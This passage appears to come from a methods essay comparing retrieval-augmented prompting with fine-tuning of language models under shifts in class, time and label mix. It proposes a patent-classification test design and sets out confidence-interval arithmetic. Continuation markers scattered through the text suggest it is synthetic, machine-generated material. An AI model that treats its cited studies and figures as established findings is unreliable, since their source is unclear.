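The weights add up to 1. Using the same weights for the clean and shifted splits removes the effect of differences in their mix of types, but this works only for types that occur in both splits.

The share of positive cases in a test can also reverse a ranking. Shu and colleagues retrained the models on a mixture in which about 17% of the functions were flawed, instead of half, and ran another function test with 17% flawed. Fine-tuned GPT-4o had a higher F1 than GPT-4o with retrieved examples in the balanced test (53.0 against 46.8), but a much lower F1 in the new test (15.4 against 39.5), because it missed 92% of the flaws.

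By accuracy, however, fine-tuning was ahead in both tests. It scored 84.5% in the new test, where calling every function safe would have scored 83.2%. The safe functions in the new test came from code that nobody had changed, whereas those in the balanced test were repaired versions of flawed functions, so the mixture may not be the only reason for the reversal.

### A fairer test

A test with patents could avoid most of these problems. Suppose a team has a pool of labelled patents up to the end of 2022. It removes some subclasses completely, from both the training data and the retrieval corpus, and then tests four groups of patents:

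| | Subclasses in the pool | Subclasses removed from the pool |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patents from early 2023 | Almost no shift | Class shift |
| Patents from 2025 | Time shift | Both shifts |

If the team uses patents from just after the pool ends, instead of a random sample from inside it, neither method will have learned from later patents. The team should keep the pool's subject codes as they stood at the end of 2022, because later corrections would leak information. It should also repeat the test with different subclasses removed, including whole families of related ones, because a missing subclass is easier to handle when close relatives remain in the pool.

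Every method should use the same base model, ideally one whose pretraining ended before 2025. The encoder should be no newer than the pool. Alternatively, the team could use a word-matching search. The methods to compare are zero-shot prompting, random examples, retrieved examples, LoRA, and LoRA trained with retrieved examples. Each should get a similar amount of tuning on patents from the pool's last year, so that no method loses only because it was badly tuned.

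In Trad and Chehab's study, ten random examples produced 84% of the gain that ten retrieved ones did, so most of the benefit of retrieved examples probably came from showing the model the task rather than from their similarity to the test case.

The team could also check whether the model uses what it retrieves. Wu and colleagues ran a similar check with questions in which a link specified which list of neighbouring atoms the model should read. When they changed only the link, the model without fine-tuning gave the same answer in 95.6% of cases, although it often quoted the link. After training on such questions, it gave the same answer in 0.1% of cases. To run this check on precedents, the team could reverse their recorded answers, as Yao and colleagues did with refund and warranty requests.

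A second run could add patents from 2023 and 2024 to both the training data and the retrieval corpus, to show how well each method uses new cases. Adding spelling mistakes to old patents would be easier than collecting new ones, but it would only test how well the methods tolerate noise, because the correct codes and the mix of subjects would stay the same.

The main result should be the change in retrieval's lead over fine-tuning:

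change in lead = (R − F on the shifted split) − (R − F on the clean split)

where R is retrieval's score and F is fine-tuning's. Both methods have the same zero-shot baseline on each split, so subtracting it from both scores makes no difference. The result is therefore also the change in the difference between their gains, and it avoids dividing by a small number as retained gain sometimes does.

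Measuring this change precisely takes many test items. Suppose each split has 1,000 patents, and exactly one of the two methods is right on 30% of them. If the lead is a few points, the 95% confidence interval for the change extends about 4.8 points on either side of the estimate. Narrowing that to 2 points on either side would take about 5,700 patents per split.

The same calculation applies to the chemistry study, where retrieval's lead fell from 10.4 points on historical reactions to 3.0 on those from 2025. If exactly one of the two models was right on 30% of the reactions in each set, the 95% confidence interval for this 7.4-point fall would run from about 4.4 to 10.4 points, so random selection of test reactions is unlikely to explain the fall. But the calculation treats reactions from the same patent as independent and leaves out differences between training runs, so a new study should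 resample whole patents and train each model several times.
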